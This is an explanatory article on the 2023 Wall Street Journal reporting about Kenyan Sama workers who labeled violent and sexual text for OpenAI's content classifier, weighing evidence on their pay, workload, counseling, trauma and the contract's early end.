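# The Wall Street Journal's 2023 report on Kenyan workers who labeled harmful text for OpenAI

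## The labeling project and how it was reported

In July 2023, several data workers in Nairobi, Kenya, said publicly that they had been traumatized by work they had done for OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. For about five months, they had read passages describing sexual abuse, violence and suicide and sorted each one into a category, so that software could learn to recognize and block such text. They told their story in *The Hidden Workforce That Helped Filter Violence and Abuse Out of ChatGPT* (2023), a Wall Street Journal podcast episode of July 11. About two weeks later, the newspaper followed it with an article.

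The story drew wide attention because of ChatGPT's success. OpenAI had released the chatbot in November 2022, and it had more than a million users within a week. Part of its appeal was that it rarely produced vile text. Microsoft's chatbot Tay had become abusive within a day of its 2016 launch, and Meta's BlenderBot 3 had made racist remarks within days of its launch in 2022. Karen Hao, the reporter who traveled to Kenya for the Wall Street Journal, attributed ChatGPT's better record partly to its filter, and therefore to the workers who were paid a few dollars an hour at most to label the examples used to train it.

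The labelers worked for Sama, not OpenAI. Sama, formerly Samasource, was a San Francisco outsourcing firm with staff in Kenya, Uganda and India. It labeled data, which means assigning categories to texts or images so that an AI system can learn to recognize them. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME investigation published six months before the podcast, reported that Sama's clients included Google, Meta and Microsoft and that it marketed itself as an "ethical AI" company. Sama is now winding down, according to *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026).

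OpenAI collected the passages and regularly sent them to Nairobi. Sama hired, paid and supervised the people who read them. Most were "agents", the most junior labelers; quality analysts checked the agents' work, and team leaders ran the teams. The workers the Wall Street Journal interviewed did not know at first that OpenAI was the client, and they did not know where the texts came from.

### From labels to a filter

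GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT, learned from hundreds of billions of words of internet text, including abusive text. Hundreds of people would have needed decades to clean that text by hand. OpenAI instead built a classifier, a model that learns from labeled examples to sort new text into categories. In Scientific American's *OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, Hao linked the decision to the company's commercial plans, saying that OpenAI was preparing to give millions of people access to its models and foresaw a public-relations crisis if the models produced hate speech.

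Markov, Zhang and colleagues at OpenAI give the fullest technical account of such a classifier in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022). They start from five categories and grade three of them by severity.

| Category | Undesired text, most severe first | Acceptable text |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | Involves minors; depicts acts that could be illegal; erotic but legal | Medical or educational |
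| Hateful content | Threatens a group or calls for violence; stereotypes a group or supports hateful statements | Mentions a group neutrally; quotes hate speech in order to comment on it |
| Violence | Extremely graphic; threatens or supports violence | Depicts violence neutrally, in context |
| Self-harm | Describes it graphically or supports it | No separate level |
| Harassment | May torment people or make harassment likelier | No separate level |

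The classifier gives every text eight scores, one for each category and one for the worst level of each graded category.

The classifier needs examples of all of these, and they are scarce in ordinary use. Among the user prompts that Markov and colleagues sampled, 0.04 percent involved self-harm and 0.017 percent contained hateful threats. They therefore combined academic datasets, web pages from the public archive Common Crawl, real traffic from OpenAI's customers, and passages they had GPT-3 write. To request these passages, they filled in a template that specified the subject, the narrator and the type of text. They used the results to build a first version of the classifier and to train the annotators.

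Human readers then label the passages one at a time. Bill Mulinya, a team leader at Sama (the podcast's transcript spells the name "Mullina"), told the Wall Street Journal that readers also had to choose a subcategory for passages with sexual content. The choice could be hard. Perrigo found a document from March 2022 in which a Sama employee asked OpenAI's researchers how to label a story in which a character's consent was ambiguous. The document contains no reply. Markov and colleagues write that they held regular sessions to settle borderline cases like this and rewrote the instructions afterwards.

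They also audited the labels. For each category, the auditors scored the annotators on ten passages that annotators had marked as undesired and ten that the classifier had rated as more likely undesired than not. They didn't draw passages at random because nearly all text is harmless, so an annotator who missed most of the harmful passages could still agree with the auditor almost every time.

To train the classifier, the researchers took a small GPT model already trained on a large body of text and replaced its final layer with eight small networks, one for each score. Training adjusts the model until its scores match the human labels. The researchers then use the improved model to score a large pool of customer text and choose what people read next. They select passages rated as probably harmful, passages with uncertain scores, and a random share. In their experiment, about 40 percent of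 the passages selected this way deserved at least one undesired label, compared with 3.4 percent of passages picked at random. The method is designed to raise the share of harmful text, which makes training the classifier much more efficient but also means that annotators spend much more of their working day reading such text.

Markov and colleagues found that training on labeled passages of real traffic made a classifier much better at detecting self-harm content. They measured performance on a scale from 0 to 1, where a higher score means finding more harmful passages with fewer false alarms. A model trained on about 90,000 public examples scored 0.06, and adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised that only to 0.09. Adding 60,000 labeled passages of real traffic raised the score to 0.62.

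The finished classifier can block harmful text before a chatbot shows it to a user, and it can remove such text from the data used to train later models. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to Perrigo that Sama's employees in Kenya had contributed to a detection tool that OpenAI eventually built into ChatGPT, and that their work had also helped efforts to clean training data. The tool mostly protected English speakers. Only about 5 percent of the training samples in the 2022 paper were in other languages, and Hao said on the podcast that someone who uses ChatGPT in Swahili is more likely to see the kind of text that the Kenyan workers had tried to keep out.

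The link between the paper and the project the Nairobi workers spent those months on is partly an inference. The podcast cites an unnamed "OpenAI research paper" for the origin of the texts. It reports that people had written some of the passages, which came from the darkest corners of the internet, and that AI systems had generated others. Markov and colleagues describe both sources. Richard Mathenge, who led another of Sama's teams, told Kantrowitz (2023) about his team's labeling options in *He Helped Train ChatGPT. It Traumatized Him*. TheWrap's reprint of the interview, *He Helped Train ChatGPT*, lists child sexual abuse material, erotic content, illegal content and nonsexual content among them. These labels correspond closely to the levels of the paper's sexual category. The paper appeared in August 2022, five months after Sama's last delivery.

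This is very probably the right paper, but it refers only to "data vendors", never mentions Sama, and doesn't establish that all the work it describes took place in Nairobi. For example, none of the press accounts describes Sama's workers reading messages from OpenAI's customers, so the selection method and its 40 percent figure may fit other annotators' work better than theirs.

### Dates, teams and contracts

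OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama in late 2021, worth about $200,000 in total, for labeling descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Sama set up one team for each subject. Some staff had previously done much milder work. Mulinya's team had been marking cars, trees and traffic signs in street photographs, and Mathenge had labeled laser-scan images for self-driving cars.

The texts began to arrive in November 2021 and came to number in the tens of thousands. According to the Wall Street Journal, the first were no more than two sentences long and later ones ran to five or six paragraphs. Perrigo gives a range from about 100 words to well over 1,000. Alex Kairu ("Cairo" in the transcript) worked on the violence team, whose passages also dealt with suicide, so the team seems to have covered at least part of the self-harm category. Mophat Okinyi, a quality analyst, worked on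 sexual content. In February 2022 Sama told the workers that the project was ending, months ahead of schedule, and in March it delivered its last labeled data. *Incident 450* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harms involving AI, gives the same chronology.

Reports differ on the number of workers. Perrigo wrote of around three dozen people across the three teams, the Wall Street Journal reported about 50, and the Guardian reported 51 in August 2023. The higher figures may include supervisors, or people who joined or left during the project, but no outlet has explained its count.

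The payments are hard to reconcile with any of these numbers. OpenAI did not pay the full $200,000 because the project stopped early; it valued the contracts at about $150,000 over the whole partnership. OpenAI paid Sama a service fee of $12.50 an hour, so $150,000 would cover 12,000 hours. Divided among three dozen people, that is about 37 nine-hour shifts each, or between seven and eight weeks of full-time work, but the project lasted about five months. Perhaps the teams grew slowly, or Sama billed for only some of its staff's time, but the published accounts do not settle the question.

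It is also unclear how much of the work on the filter was done in Nairobi. OpenAI does not disclose which outsourcing firms it uses. In *Uncovering the labor exploitation that powers AI* (2023), an interview for the Columbia Journalism Review, Perrigo called Sama the only outsourcer known to have done this work for ChatGPT. Other firms may have done it too.

### The press reports

In February 2022 Perrigo published an investigation of Sama's content moderation for Facebook, which involved checking users' posts against the platform's rules. He told CJR that he learned only after that article came out that OpenAI had also been a Sama client. He was still reporting when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and what might have been a story about a little-known language model became one about a widely discussed product.

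TIME published Perrigo's findings on January 18, 2023. He had reviewed hundreds of pages of internal documents from Sama and OpenAI, including payslips and billing records, and had interviewed four Sama employees from the project. All four asked for anonymity because they feared for their livelihoods. Both companies replied at length, disputing some points and confirming others. Most of what is publicly known about the contracts, the teams and the pay comes from this article.

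By May some of the workers were speaking under their own names. On May 19 Alex Kantrowitz published an interview with Mathenge, in which Okinyi also spoke, in his newsletter, Big Technology. The interview gives a close view of one team, but the version TheWrap reprinted wrongly describes the labeling as reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people judge a chatbot's answers and the chatbot itself learns to give better ones. OpenAI told TIME that the Nairobi labels trained a separate classifier. Hao distinguishes the two in her interview with Scientific American, describing the feedback workers as a different part of the labor supply chain.

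The podcast came next, presented by its producer, Annie Minoff, and Hao, who had interviewed Kairu, Mulinya and Okinyi in person in Nairobi. The episode came out the day the workers filed a petition with Kenya's parliament. The print article, by Hao and Deepa Seetharaman, followed about two weeks later. Asia Business Daily's *Worst Experience... Trauma from Grotesque Content, Another Harm of AI Popularity*, a South Korean summary, dates it to July 23 and reports its main finding, that workers in low-wage countries such as Kenya were suffering trauma from exposure to violent and grotesque material. A second audio episode, The Wall Street Journal's *The Human Toll of Making ChatGPT Safe for Users* (2023), came out on July 25 and also drew on Hao's interviews in Kenya.

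Others had uncovered the project and named people who had worked on it before the Journal did. The Journal mainly added testimony from three named former employees, who described in their own voices what they had read, how it had affected them at home, and what they wanted from lawmakers. It also obtained new statements from both companies. The podcast cites no payslips or contracts of its own, so TIME's documents remain the better evidence on pay and terms, while the Journal's interviews are a much richer source on the workers' lives. The two sets of evidence may not be fully independent, since Okinyi spoke to both Kantrowitz and Hao, and any of the named workers could have been among TIME's four anonymous sources.

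## What the workers say the job did to them

Alex Kairu joined Sama in May 2021 because the company had promised him training and a career. The OpenAI texts arrived six months later. He spent the project on the violence team and later told the Wall Street Journal that it was the worst experience he had ever had at a company. He began to have nightmares and to fear other people and the dark. When he saw someone holding a fork or a razor blade, he imagined people cutting themselves. He asked his brother to keep him company before he went to sleep because he was afraid he would start screaming. Kairu had always been outgoing, but as the months passed he stopped wanting to be around people. After the project ended, Sama offered him a job labeling pictures of cars. His mental health was getting worse by then, as Rowe (2023) reported in the Guardian article *'It's destroyed me completely'*, and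 he wished someone had asked him what he was going through.

Mophat Okinyi ("Mofat Okini" in the podcast's transcript) checked labels on the sexual content team, where many of the passages described the abuse of children. He had recently married a neighbor and doted on her daughter, whom he still calls his own. He didn't tell his wife what he was reading because he didn't want to scare her. But he began to keep his distance from the girl, who reminded him of the passages, and he stopped feeling anything for his wife. One day she texted him to bring home fish for dinner. He bought three pieces, one for each of them, and came home to find that she, the girl and all their belongings were gone. She later told him that he had changed and did not love her child. Rowe reports that she was pregnant when she left, which the podcast does not mention. She declined to comment to the Wall Street Journal,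 so only Okinyi's account of the breakup is public.

Okinyi also told Kantrowitz, in the interview that TheWrap reprinted, that the work had led to insomnia, anxiety, depression and panic attacks. He told Rowe that the scenes came back when he was alone or about to fall asleep, and that he had started to avoid people and to suspect those around him.

Hao returned to his story in her 2025 book about OpenAI, *Empire of AI*. According to an unsigned online summary, *The Dark Side of the AI Revolution Nobody Talks About*, he looked for psychological counseling after his wife left and found that it cost more than a full day's pay. The rest of the summary matches what he told reporters in 2023. However, it is a weak source because it says the workers sorted hundreds of thousands of texts, while TIME and the Journal reported tens of thousands.

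The two team leaders spoke mostly about other people. Bill Mulinya told the Wall Street Journal that nobody could read the passages without picturing what was happening in them. He later met moderators from other companies in Kenya, found that their experiences were much like his team's, and began to organize a union with Okinyi. Richard Mathenge saw his team become withdrawn and could tell when people did not want to come to work. He told Rowe that they ended their days on a group call, telling one another about the worst things they had read. Okinyi was on this team, so Mathenge's observations support Okinyi's account but are weaker evidence about the other teams.

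TIME's four anonymous sources all told Perrigo that the work had mentally scarred them, and one described recurring visions of a passage he had read. The four may include some of the workers named above.

Mathenge said that he and his colleagues are also proud of the project. Okinyi told Rowe that he thinks of himself as a soldier who took bullets for other people. He told the Wall Street Journal that he was glad to have helped keep ChatGPT safe, but he kept asking himself whether his work had been worth what he received in return. He and Mulinya want better pay and conditions for whoever does such work next, but they don't object to the filter itself.

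### Warning and consent

Several workers had not applied for this kind of job. Kairu had been at Sama for months when the OpenAI project began. Mulinya had answered a LinkedIn advertisement for a team leader, and Sama moved Mathenge to the project when his work on self-driving cars ended. The petitioners told Rowe that nobody had adequately warned them how brutal the material would be. Even an accurate description given in November 2021 would soon have been out of date, because the passages grew longer and, according to Mathenge, more disturbing.

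They also didn't know at first that OpenAI was the client, and throughout the project they were unsure what they were helping to build. An OpenAI spokesperson told Perrigo that the company had understood Sama's workers could opt out of any task without penalty. None of the workers' accounts describes such a choice. Mathenge said that weighing up the job beforehand would have been a luxury. He had been looking for work during the pandemic, when any job in Kenya seemed a blessing.

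Some facts suggest that the workers knowingly and freely accepted the work. Sama paid agents a monthly bonus because the material was explicit, so those who stayed knew something about what they were reading. When Sama told workers that the project was ending, some objected. One told Perrigo they had replied that the work was how they provided for their families. That shows they wanted to keep the income, but it is weak evidence that they had freely accepted the work. A signed briefing or a record of people moving to other projects would be much better evidence, but neither is public.

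### The dispute over counseling

Sama provided counselors, but the workers and the company disagree about how easy it was to see one, whether the counselors were qualified, and what Sama's managers knew.

All four of TIME's sources said that the counseling sessions were unhelpful and that they rarely had them because of pressure to get through more work. Two said Sama offered them only group sessions, and one said managers had repeatedly refused requests for individual ones. Okinyi said that after he had spent eight hours reading, a counselor would ask about his day and his plans in a session lasting 30 minutes to an hour. Mathenge recalled a counselor who asked people their names and how they found their work, and whom he considered unqualified. He also told Rowe that he had tried to tell Sama's wellness department what was happening to his team and had received a noncommittal response.

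In their petition to parliament, quoted in ITWeb Africa's *OpenAI responds to Kenya's 'toxic work' petition*, the workers went further and said they had received no psychosocial support at any time during the project. This cannot be literally true, since Okinyi and Mathenge, who both signed the petition, have described the counseling in interviews. The workers probably meant that the counseling was too poor to count as support.

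Sama's spokespeople have given several answers:

- They told Perrigo that it was "incorrect" that employees could only attend group sessions. Employees could see trained and licensed therapists individually or in groups, at any time.
- They told Rowe that therapists were available around the clock and that workers' medical benefits covered psychiatrists.
- They told the Wall Street Journal that the company's leadership had not known of the project's psychological impact, and that workers also had access to prayer and meditation rooms.
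- For a later TIME profile, Perrigo's *Mophat Okinyi*, a spokesperson wrote that nobody had told the company of mental health problems or family breakdowns while the workers were employed there.

Much of Sama's account is compatible with what the workers say. A therapist can be on call day and night and still be of little use to a labeler who has no time to leave the desk. But if managers turned down requests for individual sessions, as alleged, Sama's staff did not follow the policy it describes.

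The claim that Sama's leaders did not know is only partly convincing. Okinyi hid the work from his own wife, so he may well have hidden his troubles at home from his employer. But Mathenge says he told the wellness department about his team's condition, and if so, part of the company knew. Sama also recognized the risk by late February 2022. One of Perrigo's sources said human resources staff told the workers that the company did not want to expose them to such content again.

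An OpenAI spokesperson told Perrigo that Sama was responsible for workers' mental health provisions, and that OpenAI's "previous understanding" was that Sama offered individual counseling, limited workers' exposure to explicit content and gave sensitive material only to specially trained workers. OpenAI told TheWrap's interviewer that it had asked Sama for more information about working conditions, and that Sama had then said it was leaving content moderation. It told ITWeb Africa that it sets its own ethical and wellness standards for annotators and shares them, but it did not respond to the petition's specific claims of illness. If those standards applied in Nairobi, OpenAI could have checked whether Sama was meeting them, but it has not said that it did.

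### Self-report and diagnosis

In their petition, the workers wrote that they had developed severe mental illnesses, including PTSD, depression, anxiety and paranoia. PTSD is a clinical diagnosis, but no clinical assessment of the OpenAI team appears to have been published, only the workers' own descriptions of their symptoms. Intrusive images, nightmares and avoidance of other people are typical of PTSD, but insomnia, withdrawal and loss of feeling are also common in depression.

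Reading for a living can, in principle, cause PTSD as psychiatrists define it. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) explains that the DSM-5, the American diagnostic manual, counts repeated or extreme exposure to the distressing details of traumatic events, but excludes exposure through electronic media unless it is part of the person's work. The labelers' exposure was part of their work. It is less clear whether all of their texts described "events", because AI systems had generated some of them and Perrigo traced another to a site for erotic fiction. The workers often could not tell which texts were real, and a clinician would have to decide how much that matters.

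The closest clinical evidence comes from other former Sama employees in Nairobi, who moderated Facebook posts and are suing Meta and Sama. In December 2024, their lawyers filed medical reports by Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital (Stockwell, 2024, *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say*). Of the 185 claimants, 144 volunteered for an assessment, and Kanyanya classed 81 percent of those as having severe PTSD. In an affidavit quoted in The Citizen's *PTSD, depression and anxiety*, he wrote that many were still in a precarious emotional state about a year after they stopped the work.

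Even if none of the 41 claimants who did not volunteer to be assessed had severe PTSD, the rate among all 185 would still be high, at about 63 percent. But all 185 were seeking compensation for psychological injury, and people who felt well had less reason to join the lawsuit. There was no comparison group, and nobody had assessed the claimants before they started moderating. They had also lost their jobs, and some were migrants with uncertain work permits. The assessments are good evidence that many people who moderated for Sama became seriously ill, but the rate cannot be applied to the labelers, who worked with different material for about five months.

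Research outside the courts finds lower rates. Gauthier and colleagues surveyed 166 moderators, mostly in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines, and 26 percent scored above the threshold for probable PTSD on a questionnaire. The researchers then studied 19 moderators in the United States more closely. Five passed the same threshold, but trained interviewers found that only one had PTSD. The sample is tiny, but the gap is a good reason not to treat reported symptoms as a diagnosis.

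The interviews did find more mood disorders among these moderators than among 26 people who labeled harmless data or worked in technical support. Three of the moderators had a current mood disorder, compared with none of the others, and 58 percent had had major depression in the past, compared with 27 percent. This suggests that the disturbing content, or something that goes with it, matters more than the routine of labeling. Gauthier and colleagues can't prove this, because they had no measurements from before the moderators took the job.

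For *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (2025), Spence and DeMarco surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one international company, a large enough share to make it less likely that only the most distressed replied. Of those surveyed, 24 percent had moderate to severe psychological distress. Moderators who saw distressing material every day scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly.

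In the same survey, moderators who used their company's wellbeing services had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, which comes from exposure to other people's suffering, but their general distress was not significantly lower. Only 40 percent thought the services had improved their mental health. So even if Sama's counseling was as the company describes it, it might not have protected the labelers very well.

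### How far the evidence applies to text

Most research in this field concerns people who view images and videos. Little research exists on the psychological effects of data annotation, as Ryan (2026) notes in *Trauma behind the algorithm*, a philosophical study of people who review violent content. Ryan analyzes images and considers the conclusions relevant to text too, but does not test this. The moderators in both surveys may have reviewed text as well as pictures, but neither survey reports results for text alone.

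The Nairobi project may also have involved images. The petitioners told Rowe they had reviewed some. TIME's documents mention a separate pilot in February 2022, in which Sama collected violent and sexual images for OpenAI. It is unclear whether the images the petitioners reviewed came from this pilot.

A passage of text has no faces or sound, and its reader may doubt that it describes a real person. But people who label text lack one of the few protections available to people who moderate pictures. Meta told Stockwell that its moderators could blur graphic pictures or turn them black and white, and Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*, studied such changes as a way of protecting moderators. A labeler can't obscure a passage in the same way, because classifying it requires understanding it. Okinyi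 said that the texts became "very graphic in your mind". This fits a finding by Gauthier and colleagues that, among the international moderators who reported a traumatic experience, those who habitually think in vivid pictures had more severe PTSD symptoms.

Other conditions, such as working hours, have little to do with the medium. The moderators in that study spent an average of three hours a day on distressing material, or just under five in the American group, while the Nairobi labelers describe reading it for whole shifts. Gauthier and colleagues found no clear link between hours and symptoms, but they caution that few participants worked long enough hours for one to show up. They did find that people who had told fewer others about their work had worse symptoms of PTSD and depression, though this could be because the symptoms made them talk less. Okinyi, who told his wife nothing about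 the work, would fit either explanation.

His withdrawal from his stepdaughter also resembles the experience of an image reviewer whom Ryan cites. That worker found it hard to spend time with his own son because it brought back the child abuse material he had reviewed. Similar stories make Okinyi's account more credible, but they don't show how many of his colleagues had the same experience. Finding that out would have required examining the whole team, including the people who never spoke to a reporter.

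## What the companies answer on pay, workload and the need for the work

Sama's main defense is that it paid well for Nairobi. A spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that the company used a recognized formula for a living wage, which covers a basic but decent standard of living. Sama told the news site Quartz that it paid 26,600 to 40,000 shillings ($210 to $323) a month, according to BigDATAwire's *OpenAI Outsourced Data Labeling to Kenyan Workers* (2023). Sama said this was more than double Kenya's minimum wage and almost double what other content moderation firms in East Africa paid. OpenAI paid Sama a much higher rate, $12.50 an hour, but Sama told Perrigo that this fee also had to cover infrastructure, benefits, quality analysts and team leaders.

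There is good evidence that a job at Sama was better than most applicants' alternatives. The economists David Atkin and Antoinette Schoar ran a randomized study of 1,115 young people in Nairobi who had applied for Sama's training course. According to *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit* (Vota, 2026), those who got the training and a referral to a job at Sama earned 37 percent more per month than the comparison group. Those who got only the training had gained nothing after two and a half years, so the job itself seems to have made the difference. But the study covered Sama's jobs in general and did not assess whether the extra money was fair pay for reading abusive text.

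OpenAI said that classifying harmful material was a necessary step in detecting it and keeping it out of training data. It told Perrigo that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama managed the workers' pay. It told Kantrowitz that it had first hired Sama partly because of the firm's "commitment to good practices". In their paper on the filter, Markov and colleagues write that counselors vetted all annotators and that annotators learned of the risks before they opted in, but the Nairobi workers describe nothing like this.

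The workers who objected when the project ended had reason to, because most of the labelers moved to projects without the bonus of about $70 a month that Sama had paid for explicit material, and others lost their jobs. The bonus had added almost 30 percent to an agent's regular pay of about $240. Mathenge told Rowe that the workers felt they had been left with serious trauma and no income. Sama replied that it had given full notice and offered everyone another project.

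### Pay and the service fee

| | Dollars per hour | Share of the service fee |
|---|---|---|
| Take-home pay, according to Perrigo | 1.32 to 2.00 | 11 to 16% |
| Take-home pay, according to Sama | 1.46 to 3.74 | 12 to 30% |
| Pay, according to the Wall Street Journal | about 1.50 to 3.75 | 12 to 30% |
| Minimum wage for a Nairobi receptionist | 1.52 | 12% |
| Service fee | 12.50 | 100% |

The ranges differ most at the top, probably because they cover different jobs. Perrigo's range covers agents, who took home $1.32 to $1.44, and quality analysts, who could reach $2 if they met all their targets. Sama declined to tell him which jobs paid close to $3.74, but they were probably team leaders' jobs, which his range leaves out. The Journal's figures appear to be Sama's, rounded, so they are probably not independent evidence.

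The exchange rate may explain why the two sides give different figures for the lowest wage. Perrigo converted a basic salary of 21,000 shillings to $170, which implies about 124 shillings to the dollar, roughly the rate when his article came out. In late 2021 the rate was about 112 shillings, which would make his $1.32 wage $1.46, the bottom of Sama's range. Sama has not explained its conversion, so this is a guess, but the two sides may well agree on what the lowest-paid workers received in shillings.

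Sama's own statements are harder to reconcile. Mathenge's team worked nine hours a day, five days a week, or about 195 hours a month. At that rate, the $323 at the top of Sama's monthly range comes to $1.66 an hour, less than half of $3.74. Perhaps the monthly figures leave out team leaders or bonuses. Bonuses may also explain why Mathenge told Kantrowitz that he and his colleagues earned about $1 an hour and sometimes less, since an agent's basic salary of $170 comes to about 87 cents an hour without them.

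Kenya has no universal minimum wage, so whether the pay was above the minimum depends on which minimum is used. The lowest-paid agents took home less than the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi, although this comparison is a little unfair to Sama because the agents' pay is after tax and legal minimums normally apply before tax. Sama must have been using a much lower minimum. If $210 a month is more than double the minimum, then the minimum is below $105, but a receptionist on $1.52 an hour would earn about $296 for the same 195 hours.

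Fairwork (2025), a research project that scores employers on working conditions, has tested the living-wage claim. It first assessed Sama in 2023, at the company's invitation. It initially gave Sama no points, then awarded both points for pay after Sama promised to pay everyone a living wage calculated by the Anker method, a standard way of estimating what a decent life costs in a given place. When Fairwork reassessed Sama, it found that the company's calculation left dependents out of the cost of food, usually a poor household's largest expense. Sama raised its lowest salary in Kenya to 30,805 shillings ($238) a month in August 2025, but that was still below independent estimates that count dependents. Sama scored 3 out of 10 overall in the reassessment.

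The 32 workers Fairwork interviewed were not a representative sample, because Sama refused access to its sites and did not approve a survey of all staff. Fairwork also assessed conditions some years after the OpenAI project, and Sama has not said publicly which formula it used in 2021. If Sama used the same formula then, it would have set too low a wage for someone like Okinyi, who had a wife and stepdaughter. *The poverty of ethical AI* (Muldoon, Cant and colleagues, 2023) also reports accounts of low wages from fieldwork at three of Sama's centers in Kenya and Uganda.

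Fairwork also heard that time spent on meetings, corrections and wellness sessions could go unpaid, and Sama then changed its overtime policy to count it. If the OpenAI team was also not paid for this time, its real hourly pay was lower than any figure in the table.

Sama is right that one worker's wage understates how much of the fee went to staff. If ten agents shared one quality analyst on $2 an hour and one team leader on $3.74, the staff would together have taken home about $1.89, or 15 percent of the fee, for every hour of an agent's work that OpenAI paid for. The rest would have gone to taxes, benefits, offices, counselors and any profit. The staffing ratio here is invented, and Sama has published no breakdown.

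An OpenAI spokesman told the Journal that the company had not known that the workers received only a small fraction of the fee. Two months earlier, it had told Kantrowitz that it believed it was paying its Sama contractors $12.50 an hour. OpenAI may well not have known the exact wages, and it has not said whether it asked about them. But the contracts Perrigo saw describe the $12.50 as a payment to Sama, which, like any outsourcing firm, had costs to cover, so OpenAI should have expected the workers to get considerably less.

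Better pay would have cost OpenAI little. Doubling the take-home pay of the lowest-paid agents would have added $1.32 an hour before taxes, or about $16,000 over the 12,000 hours that $150,000 would have bought.

### The number of passages

Sama told Perrigo it asked workers to label 70 passages in a nine-hour shift, which allows about 7.7 minutes for each. Three workers told him they were expected to label 150 to 250, or one every 2.2 to 3.6 minutes. Okinyi told Rowe he viewed up to 700 a day, which leaves 46 seconds for each. Breaks would make all these times shorter.

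These counts are a poor measure of workload without the length of the passages, which ranged from a couple of sentences to well over 1,000 words. At an adult's reading speed of roughly 240 words a minute, 70 passages of 1,000 words take almost five hours to read, while 250 passages of 100 words take less than two. A worker with Sama's quota could have spent more of the day reading than a worker with the higher quota. All the figures could also be correct, but for different months, since the passages grew longer as the project went on.

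The 700 passages a day that Okinyi cited must have been short or quickly checked, because reading 700 long passages would take about 49 hours. As a quality analyst, he was checking labels, which is probably faster than choosing them. His count is useful evidence of how much he saw, but not that agents had to label that many.

The project's total hours allow a rough check of these figures. The estimated 12,000 hours make about 1,300 nine-hour shifts. At Sama's figure of 70 passages a shift, the teams would have labeled about 93,000 passages, and at the workers' figure of 150 to 250, they would have labeled 200,000 to 333,000. TIME and the Journal both reported tens of thousands, which fits Sama's figure better. However, the workers' figures would also fit if two or three people labeled each passage, as is common in this kind of work.

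OpenAI's statement that it set no targets is plausible. It paid by the hour, so it would have paid the same however many passages a labeler read in that time. Sama did set targets, and it paid agents commission for speed and accuracy. An agent who wanted the full $1.44 therefore had a reason to read faster, whatever the official quota was.

### Why the contract ended early

Sama ended the work eight months ahead of schedule, and there are several accounts of why. The best documented event is the image-collection pilot of February 2022. Perrigo obtained a billing document showing that Sama delivered 1,400 images, for which OpenAI paid $787.50, or about 56 cents each. The document lists some images under OpenAI's internal code for child sexual abuse, and others under codes for extreme sexual content and graphic violence. Some of the material was illegal under American law.

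Sama told Perrigo that the agreement had not mentioned illegal content, and that OpenAI sent "additional instructions" covering illegal categories only after the work had started. Sama's staff in East Africa objected right away. Sama said it then stopped the pilot, gave notice that it would cancel all its other work for OpenAI, and dismissed the employees who had not put the request through the proper checks.

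OpenAI called the attempt to collect images of child sexual abuse a miscommunication. It said it had never wanted such images, its filters did not need them, and it told Sama so as soon as it learned of the attempt. OpenAI had first confirmed receiving 1,400 images in categories that included this one. It later said it had not opened the images in question and so could not confirm what they showed. Both statements can be true if the first referred only to the labels on the images. The billing document shows that the two companies used the category, but not who asked for it. The "additional instructions" would settle that, but neither company has published them.

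The workers heard other reasons for the cancellation. Four employees told Perrigo that managers had blamed it on his article about Sama's work for Facebook, which TIME had published on February 14, 2022. Human resources staff had instead spoken of protecting the workers from harmful content. Three days after the article appeared, Sama's chief executive, Wendy Gonzalez, wrote to senior colleagues that the company would be "winding down the OpenAI work". Perrigo wrote that the traumatic nature of the work led to the cancellation. By August 2023, a spokesperson was telling Rowe that Sama had left the work to focus on its "core competency", labeling images for computer vision.

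Concern for staff is the least convincing of these as the main reason. Sama kept moderating Facebook posts, including videos of killings and sexual abuse, until March 2023, a year after it delivered its last labels to OpenAI. This also weakens the "core competency" explanation. But Sama's managers may have been sincerely worried about both teams, because dropping OpenAI cost the company much less. The OpenAI contracts were worth at most $200,000, and the Facebook contract was worth $3.9 million.

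The pilot and the article probably both contributed to the end of the text labeling. Gonzalez's message came soon enough after the article to suggest a connection, but the pilot was under way in the same month, and the published documents do not give the day staff raised the alarm. In July 2023 Sama told the Wall Street Journal that the cause was a dispute with OpenAI over a related project, which matches what it had told Perrigo about the pilot. If that is right, the text labeling stopped because of a problem with images, not because of any safeguard for the people reading the text.

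### Whether people had to read the text

In 2021, OpenAI had no good way of getting accurate labels without human readers. As a shortcut, Markov and colleagues had a language model write twice as many examples as they already had in their training set. They labeled most of these automatically. For example, if they had asked the model for a harmful passage, they labeled the result harmful without anyone checking it. Adding these examples made the classifier worse, probably because many of the labels were wrong.

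They also trained the classifier on public examples while using 100,000 unlabeled customer passages to push it toward features shared by both kinds of text. This raised its score for detecting self-harm to 0.28, a gain about 40 percent as large as the one from labeled customer passages and synthetic examples.

These results are good evidence that OpenAI needed human labels, but weaker evidence that it needed the ones from Nairobi. The results measure the value of labeled customer traffic, which the Sama workers may never have read. They also have no bearing on whether the work had to be organized as it was. Workers with shorter shifts, better pay and a real chance to refuse could have produced the same labels, perhaps more slowly and at a somewhat higher price.

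Newer systems need fewer labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes models that read a written policy and a text, then reason about whether the text breaks the policy. When the rules change, a developer has to retrain an older classifier, but with the newer models the developer can edit the policy instead.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) tests these models on the public examples released with the company's 2022 paper. Both score 82.9 percent on F1, a measure that combines the share of harmful text a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct. The larger of the two general-purpose models they were built from scores 80.4 percent without special training for this task. So a capable general model given a written policy can now do much of what the 2022 classifier had to learn from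 labels.

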